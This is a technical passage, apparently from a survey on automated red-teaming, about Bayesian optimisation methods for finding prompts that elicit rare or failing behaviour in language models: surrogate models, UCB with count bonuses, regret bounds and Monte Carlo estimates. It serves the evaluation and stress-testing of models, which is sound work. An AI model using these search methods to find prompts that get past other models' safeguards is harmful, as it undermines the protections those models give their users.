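Three scores give a very rough estimate of a variance. If the noise is normally distributed, the estimate has about a 10% chance of being less than a tenth of the true value and a 14% chance of being more than double it. Taking logarithms also biases the estimate downward, since the average logarithm of such estimates corresponds to 56% of the true variance.

Underestimating the noise gives individual scores too much weight. In the worked example, assuming a noise variance of 0.001 instead of 0.01 would raise the tried prompt's predicted score from 0.60 to 0.69 and shrink its standard deviation from 0.09 to 0.03. The search could then use many queries near a mediocre prompt because of one lucky score.

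The procedure may fail when responses are scored 0 or 1, because three identical scores have a sample variance of zero, and zero has no logarithm. But these scores don't need a separate noise model, because their variance is always v(1 − v), where v is the expected score. The evaluator can use the surrogate's current prediction as v, keeping it slightly away from 0 and 1.

### Surrogates with a fixed set of parameters

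Another way to build a surrogate is to write the expected score as f(z; W), a function of fixed form with unknown parameters W. The evaluator gives W a prior distribution π(W), and Bayes' rule updates it:

p(W | scores) ∝ p(scores | W) · π(W).

The likelihood, p(scores | W), is high when the predictions f(z; W) are close to the observed scores relative to the noise. Each plausible value of W gives a prediction for an untried prompt. The average of these predictions is the posterior mean, and their spread is the posterior standard deviation. Some models have exact formulas for both, but for others the evaluator has to approximate them with random draws of W. Zhang and colleagues compare four models of this kind.

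Bayesian linear regression sets f(z; W) = Wᵀz, so the predicted score rises or falls steadily in each direction. It is fast and has an exact posterior, but it cannot represent a peak. If the behaviour appears only at a moderate level of some feature, such as bluntness, the regression will still predict the highest score at an edge of the candidate set.

A finite-rank Gaussian process first converts z into a list of p fixed features, φ(z), and sets f(z; W) = φ(z)ᵀW. If the entries of W have independent standard normal priors, this is exactly a Gaussian process with kernel φ(z)ᵀφ(z′). The posterior mean of W is

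(ΦᵀΦ + τ²I)⁻¹ Φᵀs,

where Φ has one row of features for each query. The matrix to invert is now p × p. The drawback is that p numbers determine the whole function. Once the data have pinned those numbers down, the model is confident about every prompt, including prompts that resemble nothing tried so far.

A Bayesian neural network passes z through several layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. Ordinary training finds one good set of weights, whereas the Bayesian version keeps a distribution over possible weights, called the posterior, which has no exact formula. Networks that fit the observed scores equally well tend to give similar predictions near the tried prompts and different ones elsewhere, and the spread of these predictions provides the standard deviation.

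The last of the four is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns z into a probability distribution over a hidden vector, and its decoder turns a random draw from that distribution into a score, so repeated draws give a range of predictions. It can be trained by minimising the prediction error plus a weighted penalty for hidden distributions that differ from a standard normal. The width of the range then depends on the weight as well as the data.

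### How accurate the four models were

Zhang and colleagues tested the surrogates on prompts that ask a language model to sort words alphabetically. The target models were GPT-3.5-turbo and the older text-davinci-003. They scored each response by its cosine similarity to the correct answer. For candidate sets of 50, 100, 200 and 500 prompts, they trained each surrogate on 70% of the prompts, with five scores per prompt. They approximated the true expected score of each remaining prompt by averaging 50 scores.

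They measured the typical size of the prediction errors and the coverage, which is the share of held-out prompts whose average score fell inside the surrogate's 90% interval. A surrogate with honest uncertainty should have coverage close to 90%. (The averages of 50 scores still contain a little noise, so even a perfect model would fall slightly short.)

With 50 prompts, all four models had large errors and intervals that were too narrow, and their differences were insignificant. All improved with more data, but linear regression improved least. The Bayesian neural network had the lowest errors and the highest coverage overall. Even with 500 prompts, the autoencoder was less accurate than the Bayesian neural network. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the Bayesian neural network in their other experiments.

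The smallest training set behind these results took 175 queries (35 prompts with five scores each), and the largest took 1,750. Many searches have to make all their choices with fewer than 175 scores, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer a neural network with so little data. It also covers only one task with a graded score. For a small budget, a Gaussian process with a sensible length scale is at least easier to inspect, because the evaluator can see which tried prompts drive a given prediction.

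### INSTINCT and the case for neural networks

The case for neural surrogates goes back to *Use Your INSTINCT*, which argued that a Gaussian process is not flexible enough to model how a language model's performance depends on an instruction. Its method, INSTINCT, is a successor to InstructZero, the soft-prompt search described above, and uses a small neural network instead.

INSTINCT's main innovation was the input to this network. Vicuna, the open model that wrote the instructions, reads the soft prompt and some solved examples and computes an internal vector at each position. INSTINCT gave the network the final-layer vector at the last position, just before Vicuna begins to write. Two soft prompts that lead Vicuna to write the same instruction are likely to have similar vectors there, even if the soft prompts themselves are far apart. Vicuna's weights never change, so the search could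 compute these vectors once for a fixed list of soft prompts and retrain only the small network after each score.

INSTINCT trained one set of neural network weights instead of using a full Bayesian neural network. It calculated uncertainty from the gradient, which measures how the prediction would change if each weight changed slightly. In effect, the gradient serves as the feature list φ(z) in the finite-rank formula. The prediction for a prompt is uncertain if it depends on combinations of weights that the earlier scores did little to constrain.

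INSTINCT consistently outperformed earlier methods when it optimised instructions for ChatGPT. But it differs from InstructZero in both its representation and its surrogate, so its better results do not show that InstructZero's Gaussian process caused the gap. A Gaussian process can also take a language model's internal vectors as input.

### Learning the prior from other models

The surrogates described so far start each search with only the text of the prompts. Evaluators often also have results from running the same prompts on other models. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, builds a Gaussian process prior from such results. It scores a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The prior mean for a prompt is the share of earlier models that failed on it. The prior covariance between two prompts is the sample covariance of their scores across those models.

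Suppose an evaluator has results from five earlier models. Prompts A and B made models 1 and 2 fail, while prompt C made models 3 and 4 fail. All three prompts have a prior mean of 0.4. The covariance of A with itself and with B is 0.3, its covariance with C is −0.2, and the noise variance is 0.1. If the new model fails on A, the predicted failure rate for B rises to 0.4 + (0.3/0.4) × 0.6 = 0.85, and the prediction for C falls to 0.4 − (0.2/0.4) × 0.6 = 0.10. The calculation doesn't use the wording of the prompts, so it can give very different predictions for two prompts that differ only by the word "not".

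If there are no earlier results for the prompts, ProEval uses text embeddings instead. It can train a small network on top of the embeddings, choosing the network's weights and the kernel settings to maximise the likelihood of earlier models' scores on other prompts. It then makes a prediction for a new prompt based on its similarity to prompts that caused failures before.

Huang and colleagues tested both approaches on nine benchmarks by estimating the overall failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1% of the questions. Using a prior from earlier models' scores gave a smaller error than random sampling on all nine. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the error was 1.1 percentage points, against 6.2 for random sampling. Estimates that used a trained text encoder beat random sampling on only four benchmarks, and those that used untrained embeddings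 did so on two. Most of the benefit therefore came from the earlier models' scores rather than from similarity in wording.

These tests measured the error in an average, where mistakes on individual prompts can cancel out. A search for the worst prompt needs individual predictions that are accurate, or at least correctly ranked. ProEval also uses the embedding-based surrogates to search for failures.

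### When earlier models mislead

The learned prior relies on the new model resembling the earlier ones. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues built the prior from one source model at a time. For closely related models, such as Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error in the estimated failure rate was below 1 percentage point. With Gemma 3 12B as the source, the error exceeded 10 points. They report that a poor choice of source models can increase the error up to a hundredfold.

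ProEval guards against this by grouping models whose scores on other benchmarks follow similar patterns. It builds the prior only from models in the target model's group, and gives no estimate if the group has fewer than three models. This check requires the target model's results on other benchmarks. A newly released model has none, so ProEval builds the prior from all the earlier models.

Grouping doesn't help with prompts on which no earlier model showed the behaviour. The prior mean for such a prompt is 0, and so are its variance and its covariance with every other prompt. The posterior prediction therefore stays at 0 with no uncertainty, whatever scores come in, even if the new model shows the behaviour on that very prompt. A surrogate built this way can find failures that a new model shares with earlier ones, but not new ones. Adding an ordinary text-based kernel to the learned covariance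 would restore some uncertainty.

### Yes-or-no scores

ProEval's scores are all 0 or 1, but its surrogate assumes normally distributed noise with the same variance for every prompt, which is strictly speaking wrong. The surrogate can predict failure rates below 0 or above 1, and the true noise variance is 0.25 for a prompt that fails half the time but about 0.01 for one that fails 1% of the time.

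The textbook remedy is a Gaussian process classifier. It models an unbounded hidden quantity for each prompt and passes it through an S-shaped function to get a probability between 0 and 1. The posterior then has no exact formula, so the evaluator has to approximate it.

Huang and colleagues tried a standard classifier, but it often did worse than the Gaussian-noise surrogate. On StrategyQA, the classifier's error was 16.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the Gaussian-noise surrogate with a trained text encoder and 6.2 for random sampling. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the errors were 5.2, 1.7 and 6.5, respectively. Huang and colleagues kept the Gaussian-noise model because its formulas are exact and fast, and they suspect that the classifier's approximation errors may cancel out the benefit of a more realistic noise model. They also tried rounding each prediction to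 0 or 1, which was less stable.

They caution that they did not study classifiers enough to draw firm conclusions. Their benchmarks also contained many failures, and the Gaussian approximation is least accurate when almost every score is zero, so an evaluator looking for a rare behaviour has more reason to try a classifier.

### Language models as surrogates

A language model can also serve as the surrogate. The evaluator puts the earlier trials and their scores into the model's context and asks it to predict the score of a new one. This is useful for elicitation because the model can read candidate prompts directly, without an embedding, and can draw on general knowledge about which requests models tend to refuse.

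The published tests use inputs other than prompts. *Reproducibility Study of: Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov, 2025) re-examined LLAMBO, in which a language model suggests settings for machine-learning algorithms and predicts how well they will perform. The study replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama 3.1 70B. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, made the most accurate predictions, and Gaussian processes gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates. The language model was less accurate than either, and the true result fell outside its stated range too often. Removing the task descriptions made both problems worse. Smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B, sometimes gave unstable or unusable answers.

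The language model was more useful for other steps of the search. It chose better starting points than random or evenly spaced designs, and it proposed better candidates than the standard samplers. Both steps depend more on general knowledge than on estimating uncertainty carefully.

In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) examined where a language model's predictions come from when data are scarce. They gave several models the same few points from an unknown function, varied the instructions, and asked for the function's value elsewhere. The wording of the instructions acted much like a prior. Naming the correct type of function improved the predictions, and naming the wrong type made them worse. A warning that many functions could fit the data widened the range of answers, but an irrelevant warning about food had little effect.

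The answers stayed closer to the observed points when each request covered a single value. When one request covered the whole list, each answer depended on those already written. The resulting curves were smoother but fitted the stated type of function less well, and the warning had much less effect.

Lei and Cooper also compared the models' uncertainty with how much freedom the data left at each point. The correlation was often weak or negative under neutral wording, so the models were sometimes more confident where the data constrained the answer less, which would misdirect exploration. The warning improved the correlation, mainly when the questions were separate.

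The language models could also reach different final predictions from the same data when the scores arrived in a different order, whereas a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel gives the same posterior in any order. The language models' confidence first fell and then recovered as points accumulated.

These effects also appeared in optimisation. On the Branin function, a standard test problem that was probably in GPT-4o's training data, asking GPT-4o separate questions gave better results than using a Gaussian process. The advantage disappeared when Lei and Cooper moved the function's best points away from their usual positions. In a battery-design task, where the prompt named the physical quantities, GPT-5.4 outperformed the conventional methods. The experiments mostly used noise-free functions and asked for answers without written reasoning, so models that reason first may do better.

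An evaluator's own theory could mislead a language-model surrogate in the same way. If the evaluator writes in the instructions that fictional settings tend to work, the surrogate will probably predict high scores for prompts with fictional settings, whether or not the target model is vulnerable to them. At a minimum, the evaluator should keep the wording fixed throughout a search, shuffle the order of earlier results and test the predictions on scores withheld from the surrogate. Asking the surrogate about each candidate separately would also take 100,000 queries for a search with 500 candidates and 200 rounds.

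Other methods still use the language model's knowledge but calculate uncertainty statistically. *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization* (2025) trains a language model to predict scores and gives it a Bayesian final layer, which works like Bayesian linear regression on the model's learned features. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), a language-model agent runs the search, but a conventional surrogate calculates the predictions and their uncertainty. The agent can accept, refine or override the surrogate's suggestion for the next query.

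## Choosing the next prompt by an upper confidence bound

The upper confidence bound (UCB) of a candidate prompt is its posterior mean μ(z) plus a multiple, β, of its posterior standard deviation σ(z):

μ(z) + β · σ(z),

and the search queries the candidate with the highest value. The result is an optimistic estimate, a score that the prompt could plausibly have given the data so far.

A prompt can have a high UCB because its predicted score is high or because the surrogate's prediction is very uncertain. In the second case the query may well return a low score, but the prompt's UCB then falls and the search moves on. An estimate that is too high therefore lasts only until the search queries that prompt. A search that ignores uncertainty may never query a prompt whose estimate is too low, so that error can last indefinitely.

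The worked example in the previous section had one prompt already tried, one similar to it and one unrelated. The choice between them depends on β.

| Prompt | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | UCB with β = 1 | UCB with β = 2 | UCB with β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried | 0.60 | 0.09 | **0.69** | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| Similar | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.66 | **0.80** | 1.36 |
| Unrelated | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | **1.40** |

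With β = 1 the search repeats the tried prompt, with β = 2 it tests the similar one, and with β = 6 it tests a prompt far from both. No prompt can score 1.40, but this doesn't matter because the search uses these values only to rank prompts.

With β = 0 the search would only exploit, and with a very large β it would explore almost exclusively. In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) point out that pure exploration doesn't use the scores. With a fixed Gaussian process, it would choose the same prompts whatever the target model answered.

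For a rare behaviour, UCB starts as pure exploration. If the prior mean is zero, the length scale is fixed and every score so far is zero, then all the posterior means are zero and UCB queries the most uncertain candidate. This is a reasonable way to begin because, as Srinivas and colleagues note, such a search collects at least 63% as much information as the best set of the same number of queries. Once a query succeeds, the posterior means differ and the search starts to favour prompts near the success.

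### A schedule for beta

Srinivas and colleagues derived a value of β that comes with a guarantee. For a candidate set of N prompts, the multiplier for the t-th query is

β_t = √(2 log(N t² π² / 6δ)),

where δ is the probability of failure that the evaluator will accept. (They write β for the square of this multiplier.) With 500 candidates and δ = 0.1, the multiplier is 4.2 for the first query and 6.3 for the 200th.

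The formula comes from a bound on the tails of the normal distribution. The probability that a prompt's expected score lies more than β standard deviations from its posterior mean is at most exp(−β²/2). The schedule keeps the sum of these probabilities over all candidates and all rounds to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval μ ± β_t·σ contains the true expected score in every round. The multiplier has to grow because each new round adds N more intervals that could miss the true score.

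The guarantee concerns regret. The regret of one query is the difference between the best candidate's expected score and that of the prompt queried:

r_t = v(x*) − v(x_t).

The cumulative regret R_T is the sum of the regrets over all T queries. Suppose the best candidate has an elicitation probability of 0.8, and three queries go to prompts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The regrets are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, so R_3 is 1.3 and the average is 0.43. The evaluator can't observe these numbers, since the best candidate is unknown. But the best prompt queried has a regret no larger than the average, so if the average regret shrinks to zero, the elicitation probability of the best prompt queried approaches that of the best candidate.

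An evaluator may care more about the single worst response than about a prompt's average. *BOReFT* proves a result for this case that holds for any way of choosing queries. With probability at least 1 − δ, the highest observed score is at least

v(x*) − R_T/T − Δ√(log(1/δ) / 2T),

where Δ is the range of possible scores. For scores between 0 and 1, a budget of 200 and δ = 0.05, the last term is only 0.09, so the average regret matters most.

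### Information gain and the regret bound

The bound on regret depends on how quickly queries can reduce uncertainty. The information gain of a set of queries measures how much their scores reveal about v. For a Gaussian process it equals

½ log |I + K/τ²|,

where K is the matrix of prior covariances among the queried prompts and τ² is the noise variance. It also builds up query by query. Each query adds ½ log(1 + σ²/τ²), where σ is the prompt's posterior standard deviation just before the query.

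In the worked example, the first query adds 0.80. A second query would add another 0.80 if it went to the unrelated prompt, 0.54 if it went to the similar prompt, and 0.29 if it repeated the first. Let γ_T be the largest information gain that any T queries could achieve. If the evaluator rescales the scores so that no prompt has a prior variance above 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R_T ≤ β_T · √(C · T · γ_T), where C = 8 / log(1 + 1/τ²).

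Optimism works because it limits the regret of each query, provided all the confidence intervals hold. The search queries the prompt with the highest UCB, so this UCB is at least as high as the best candidate's UCB, which is at least the best candidate's true expected score. The queried prompt's own expected score is at most 2β_t·σ below its UCB, so its regret is at most 2β_t·σ.

The search can choose a prompt that scores far below the best one only if the surrogate was very uncertain about that prompt, and querying such a prompt provides a lot of information. The total information can't exceed γ_T, which limits how many of these poor choices the search can make.

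The bound's usefulness depends on the kernel. With a linear kernel on d features, γ_T grows like d·log T. With the kernel used in the worked example, it grows no faster than (log T)^(d+1). In both cases the average regret eventually goes to zero. If the scores of different prompts were independent, however, every new prompt would add the same amount of information, and γ_T would grow in proportion to T until the search had tried every candidate. Until then, the bound would give no useful guarantee, because no rule could predict one prompt's score from another's.

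### The bound on a realistic budget

Suppose an evaluator has 500 candidate prompts and 200 queries, with δ = 0.1, a linear kernel on ten features, a prior standard deviation of 0.2 and a noise variance of 0.01. A standard calculation shows that γ_T is no more than 22. The average regret is then at most 0.93, when the largest possible regret is 1. The bound doesn't fall below 0.1 until about 63,000 queries, which is enough to test each prompt 126 times.

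The regret bound covers the worst case, so the search may do much better. The bound shows that regret depends on how well the results for some prompts predict the results for others, but it can't justify choosing UCB for a budget of a few hundred queries.

The bound also assumes that the true scores behave like a random draw from the Gaussian process prior, with the right kernel and normal noise of known variance. This fails if, say, a one-word edit decides whether the target model refuses. The confidence intervals near that edit will then be too narrow, and the search may skip a prompt that works.

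Srinivas and colleagues have a second theorem that covers any fixed score function smooth enough for the kernel, without assuming that the function is a random draw. But it needs a much larger multiplier, which would exceed 1,700 at the 200th query with the information gain in the example above. The posterior mean would then have almost no influence on the choice, and the search would query the most uncertain prompt each time.

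Even the first schedule explores more than it needs to. On random test functions, Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing the square of the multiplier by five. In the example with 500 candidates, this would lower the multiplier's range from 4.2–6.3 to 1.9–2.8. In their tests on sensor data, UCB did at least as well as other common rules at finding the hottest of 46 temperature sensors and the slowest point on a motorway with 357 traffic sensors. But they estimated the kernel for these tests from earlier readings of the same sensors, so their surrogate was probably much more accurate than one with a kernel based on text embeddings would be.

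### The count bonus

Zhang and colleagues modify UCB by adding a term that depends on how often the search has already queried a prompt. Their rule is

μ(z) + β_t · (σ(z) + b(n)),

where n is the number of past queries to the prompt and b(n) is the count bonus. The bonus is always positive and shrinks to zero as n grows.

Suppose the search must choose between prompts A, B and C, with β = 0.7 and a bonus of 0.2/√(n + 1).

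| Prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | Past queries | Plain UCB | Bonus | Modified UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 8 | **0.635** | 0.067 | 0.682 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.604 | 0.141 | **0.703** |
| C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.570 | 0.100 | 0.640 |

Plain UCB queries A for a ninth time, while the modified rule queries B, which the search has tried only once. If the new score leaves B's mean at 0.45 and lowers its standard deviation to 0.17, B's value falls to 0.650 and the search returns to A.

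Without the bonus, the search could stay with A for a long time. Suppose A's mean remains 0.60, its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and querying A does not change the estimates for B or C. With β fixed at 0.7, plain UCB would query A about 600 more times before it tried B again.

The count bonus also protects against an overconfident surrogate. The learned prior in ProEval, for example, gives a mean of zero and no uncertainty to any prompt on which no earlier model failed. Plain UCB would never choose such a prompt while another candidate had a positive value, however large β was. The count bonus depends only on the number of queries, so a mistake in the surrogate can't remove it.

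For the same reason, the bonus doesn't account for similarity between prompts. An untried close paraphrase of a prompt that has failed twenty times gets the same bonus as a prompt unlike anything tried so far. If there are many more candidates than queries, most prompts remain untried and have the same bonus, b(0), so the bonus can't help choose among them. It mainly makes the search less likely to repeat prompts.

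That can be harmful when responses score 0 or 1. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.3 fails on its first query 70% of the time, so a search that rarely repeats prompts will overlook many that work. The size of the bonus therefore matters. Zhang and colleagues use a bonus of 2/√(n + 1) in a theorem about growing candidate sets. With that bonus, even an untried prompt with a mean and standard deviation of zero would score 1.40 in the example above, compared with 1.10 for A, so the search would try nearly every new prompt before returning to A.

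### Why the search eventually finds the best candidate

Zhang and colleagues prove that their rule is consistent. For a fixed, finite candidate set, the expected score of the prompt that the search returns converges to that of the best candidate as the budget T goes to infinity. They assume that β_t grows without limit and that the search maximises the rule exactly, using exact posterior means and standard deviations. Some surrogates can only estimate these by sampling.

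1. As scores accumulate, every candidate's posterior mean and standard deviation settle towards finite limits.
2. If the search queries a candidate without end, the average of its observed scores converges to its true expected score. Its posterior standard deviation therefore goes to zero, and so does its bonus.
3. Dividing the rule by β_t doesn't change which candidate is highest. It gives μ/β_t + σ + b(n), and the first term vanishes as β_t grows.
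4. There are finitely many candidates and endlessly many queries, so the search must query at least one candidate, K, without end. By steps 2 and 3, K's divided value goes to zero.
5. Suppose the search stops querying another candidate, J, after c queries. J's divided value then approaches its remaining standard deviation plus b(c), which is above zero. J eventually has a higher value than K, so the search can't go on choosing K. This contradicts step 4.
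6. The search therefore queries every candidate without end. All the observed averages converge to the true expected scores, and the candidate with the highest average is a best one.

Both changes to the rule are necessary for this argument. With a fixed β, step 3 fails, and a prompt with a low predicted score may never get another query. Without the bonus, step 5 fails for a prompt where the surrogate's uncertainty is already zero. Such a prompt would still need queries, because the search returns the prompt with the highest observed average, not the one with the highest prediction.

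The search is guaranteed to find the best prompt because it eventually tests every prompt as often as necessary. The argument would hold even if the surrogate's predictions were wrong, provided they stayed within fixed limits and the standard deviation shrank for any prompt queried indefinitely. Ignoring the surrogate and querying the candidates in rotation would give the same guarantee.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it guarantees nothing about performance on small budgets. In one setting that Zhang and colleagues tested, with 500 candidates and 250 queries, the search can query at most half of the candidates. They state that their theory covers only consistency and that the evidence for efficiency comes from experiments.

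Convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose β_t = √(log t), which meets the theorem's condition, and the bonus is again 0.2/√(n + 1). Suppose also that the current leader has a mean of 0.60 and the surrogate wrongly assigns the best prompt a mean and standard deviation of zero. The best prompt can't get its first query until 0.2·β_t exceeds 0.60, at about query 8,100. If that query fails and the surrogate's prediction doesn't change, the second can't come before about query 66 million.

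### Setting beta and the bonus in practice

Theory is little help to an evaluator choosing β and the bonus for a small budget. Zhang and colleagues propose choosing them by running simulated searches, which use no extra target-model queries.

They first fit a Gaussian process to the warm-up scores and use it to generate artificial scores for every candidate. They then run a complete search on these scores for each combination of β and bonus they are considering. They choose the combination whose search returns the prompt with the highest mean under the fitted model.

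The weakness is that the model is fitted to only the 15 warm-up scores. If all 15 are zero, as they usually would be for a rare behaviour, the simulated scores are nearly flat and the comparison can't distinguish the settings.

The simulation is probably also biased towards too little exploration. The artificial scores vary around the fitted model's mean, which peaks near the best warm-up prompts and returns to an average value far from them. A simulated search therefore never finds an excellent prompt in an unexplored region, although the real candidate set may contain one. An evaluator could correct this by drawing a different random score function from the Gaussian process for each simulated search and judging the result against that function.

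The theoretical schedules also conflict with a fixed budget. In both theorems β grows over time, so the search gives more and more weight to uncertainty, but information from the last query can't guide another one. An evaluator who knows the budget in advance has reason to explore early and lower β towards the end.

### Other acquisition functions

UCB is one of several common rules, all of which can use the same surrogate.

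Expected improvement is the average amount by which a prompt's score would exceed a reference value s*, usually the best so far, counting any shortfall as zero. For a normally distributed prediction it equals

(μ − s*) · Φ(u) + σ · φ(u), where u = (μ − s*)/σ,

and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. With s* = 0.60, it is 0.020 for prompt A in the example above, 0.032 for B and 0.008 for C. It therefore chooses B without a count bonus and without a β to set.

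If responses score 0 or 1 and the reference value s* is the best observed score, a single success raises s* to 1. No later response can score higher, so the rule becomes mostly meaningless. Using the highest posterior mean as the reference value avoids this.

Log expected improvement is the logarithm of expected improvement. In exact arithmetic, both reach their maximum at the same point, but expected improvement can become so small that a computer rounds it to zero over large parts of the search space. The logarithm preserves the differences between these small values, which helps an optimiser find the maximum.

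Thompson sampling takes one draw from the posterior and queries the candidate with the highest score under that draw. It therefore selects each prompt with a probability equal to that prompt's chance of being the best under the surrogate. If the uncertainties of A, B and C are independent, it chooses them about 62%, 24% and 14% of the time.

The knowledge gradient is the expected rise in the highest posterior mean after one more query. A query can score well because of what it would reveal about other prompts, even if the queried prompt is unlikely to be the best. The knowledge gradient takes more computation than an upper confidence bound, because the search must compute how each possible query would change the predictions for all candidates.

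### How the rules compare

Ngo, Phan-Trong and colleagues (2026) compared twelve acquisition functions in *Adaptive Acquisition Selection for Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models*, using 30 artificial test functions and 20 problems that involved tuning machine-learning algorithms. For each method, they added up the distance between the best result so far and the optimum over the whole run, then divided this total by the best method's total on the same problem. A value of 1 would mean that a method was best on every problem.

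Expected improvement averaged 1.34, log expected improvement 1.36, the knowledge gradient 1.66, UCB 1.75 and Thompson sampling 2.07. Querying the best posterior mean averaged 1.42, which was better than UCB, while querying the highest standard deviation averaged 7.02. No rule was reliable on every problem. Expected improvement, for example, ranked anywhere from 1st to 34th among 38 methods.

Pure exploitation may work less well for elicitation than it did on these test functions. The measure favours early progress, and such functions usually return informative values from the first query. When the target behaviour is rare, the posterior mean cannot guide the choice of prompt until some prompt scores above zero.

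In Ngo and colleagues' own method, a language model chooses the acquisition function before each query from a summary of the search so far. This method averaged 1.21. The language model switched to exploration when progress stalled and relied more on the posterior mean near the end of the budget. Without the remaining budget in the summary, the average worsened to 1.40, which supports exploring less as the budget runs out.

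*BOReFT* (September 2026) reported a comparison closer to language-model prompts. The task was to find a hidden word, and after each guess the search received a score for how similar the two words were in meaning. The search chose points in the learned code space described earlier, and a language model turned each point into a word. The comparison used five hidden words from the model's training set and five new ones, with three runs for each. Every run had 500 evaluations and started from ten words with known scores.

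| Acquisition function | Training words found | New words found | Repeated guesses, training words | Repeated guesses, new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log expected improvement | 6 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 51% | 45% |
| UCB | 4 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 46% | 44% |
| Thompson sampling | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 20% | 21% |

Thompson sampling repeated itself least but also found the fewest words, succeeding in 5 of 30 runs against 14 for log expected improvement. That gap is unlikely to be chance alone. The difference between log expected improvement and UCB is much less certain, because it is only four runs out of 30, about one standard error, and the 30 runs involve only ten different words.

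The experiment also tested UCB with only one setting, a fixed β of 0.2. With that value, UCB would choose the tried prompt by a wide margin in the three-prompt example at the start of this section, so this version explored very little. A larger or changing β might have done better or worse.

The task was also easier than eliciting a rare behaviour. Each guess, even a poor one, received a graded score for how close it was, and the scores had no noise because the language model always turned the same point into the same word.

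## Estimating the posterior mean and spread by Monte Carlo

An upper confidence bound requires a posterior mean and standard deviation for every candidate prompt. Both have exact formulas for a Gaussian process and for any surrogate model that is linear in its unknown parameters W. If the posterior for W is normal with mean m and covariance matrix V, the predicted score Wᵀz has mean mᵀz and variance zᵀVz.

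A neural network has no closed-form formulas for the posterior mean and spread of its predictions. The posterior over its weights is not a standard distribution, and the prediction is a non-linear function of the weights, so the prediction at the average weights generally differs from the average prediction. Suppose a surrogate has a single weight W and predicts a score of 1/(1 + e^(−W)), and that the posterior gives W = 0 and W = 4 probability 1/2 each. The two predictions are 0.50 and 0.98, so the posterior mean is 0.74. Using the average weight, 2, gives 0.88 and no estimate of the spread.

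Monte Carlo estimation avoids the formulas by drawing random values of W from the posterior and seeing how the predictions vary. *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) points out that acquisition functions built on such draws have made it much easier to use surrogates other than Gaussian processes.

### From parameter draws to an upper confidence bound

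Zhang and colleagues use the following procedure in each round.

1. Draw K sets of parameters, W₁ to W_K, from the posterior given the scores so far.
2. For every candidate z, compute the K predictions f(z; W₁) to f(z; W_K).
3. Take their average as the estimated posterior mean: μ̂(z) = (1/K) · Σ f(z; W_k).
4. Take their sample standard deviation as the estimated spread: σ̂(z) = √( Σ (f(z; W_k) − μ̂(z))² / (K − 1) ).
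5. Insert both in the upper confidence bound, add the count bonus, and query the candidate with the highest value.

The divisor is K − 1 because the deviations are measured from the sample mean, which is always a little closer to the draws than the true mean is.

With 100 draws and 500 candidates, each round requires 50,000 predictions from a small network, which an ordinary computer can make quickly. Getting the draws in step 1 is usually harder.

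The predictions in step 2 have to be expected scores, not simulated responses. Software for Bayesian models often offers both, but simulated responses include the noise of a single response. If a response scores 0 or 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, a prompt with a posterior standard deviation of 0.05 would appear to have a spread of 0.40, and a prompt with 0.20 would appear to have 0.45. The spread would then barely distinguish prompts whose expected scores are well estimated from those whose expected scores are still very uncertain.

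### An example with five draws

Suppose K = 5, and the five draws give these predictions for two prompts.

| Prompt | Predictions | Mean | Spread | UCB with β = 0.3 | UCB with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.224 | 0.567 | **0.724** |
| Q | 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.049 | **0.595** | 0.629 |

For P, the squared deviations from 0.50 add up to 0.20. Dividing by 4 gives 0.05, and the square root gives a spread of 0.224. The search queries Q if β is 0.3 and P if β is 1. Q's mean is 0.08 higher than P's, and P's spread is 0.174 larger than Q's, so the choice switches from Q to P at β = 0.08/0.174 ≈ 0.46.

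Five draws are too few to make this ranking reliable. The standard error of an estimated mean is the spread divided by √K, which is 0.100 for P and 0.022 for Q. Q's lead of 0.08 is smaller than the standard error of P's mean alone. If the predictions are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated spread is about σ/√(2(K − 1)), or 0.079 for P. Another five draws could easily move the switching point far from 0.46.

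With 100 draws, the two errors for P would fall to 0.022 and 0.016. Halving them again would take 400 draws.

The error in the upper confidence bound combines the two. For normally distributed predictions the errors in the mean and the spread are independent, so its standard error is

σ · √(1/K + β²/(2(K − 1))).

A large β magnifies the error from the estimated spread. In one set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues used 100 draws and β = √(2 log t), which reaches 3.5 at the 500th query. The standard error is then 0.27 times the posterior standard deviation and comes mostly from the estimated spread. When β is 1, the standard error is 0.12 times the posterior standard deviation.

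The formula based on a normal distribution understates the error in the estimated spread when the posterior is skewed, as it may well be for a rare behaviour. Suppose that a prompt's predicted score is 0.9 in 2% of posterior draws and 0 in the rest. The true posterior mean is 0.018 and the spread is 0.126, but the error in the estimated spread is nearly five times what the formula gives. With 100 draws, there is a 13% chance that none of them predicts 0.9, and with 20 draws the chance is 67%. Both estimates are then exactly zero, and only the count bonus can lead the search to query the prompt.

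### Choosing the largest of many noisy estimates

Sampling error does more harm when the search compares hundreds of candidates, because the search selects the candidate with the highest estimate, and that estimate is likely to be too high.

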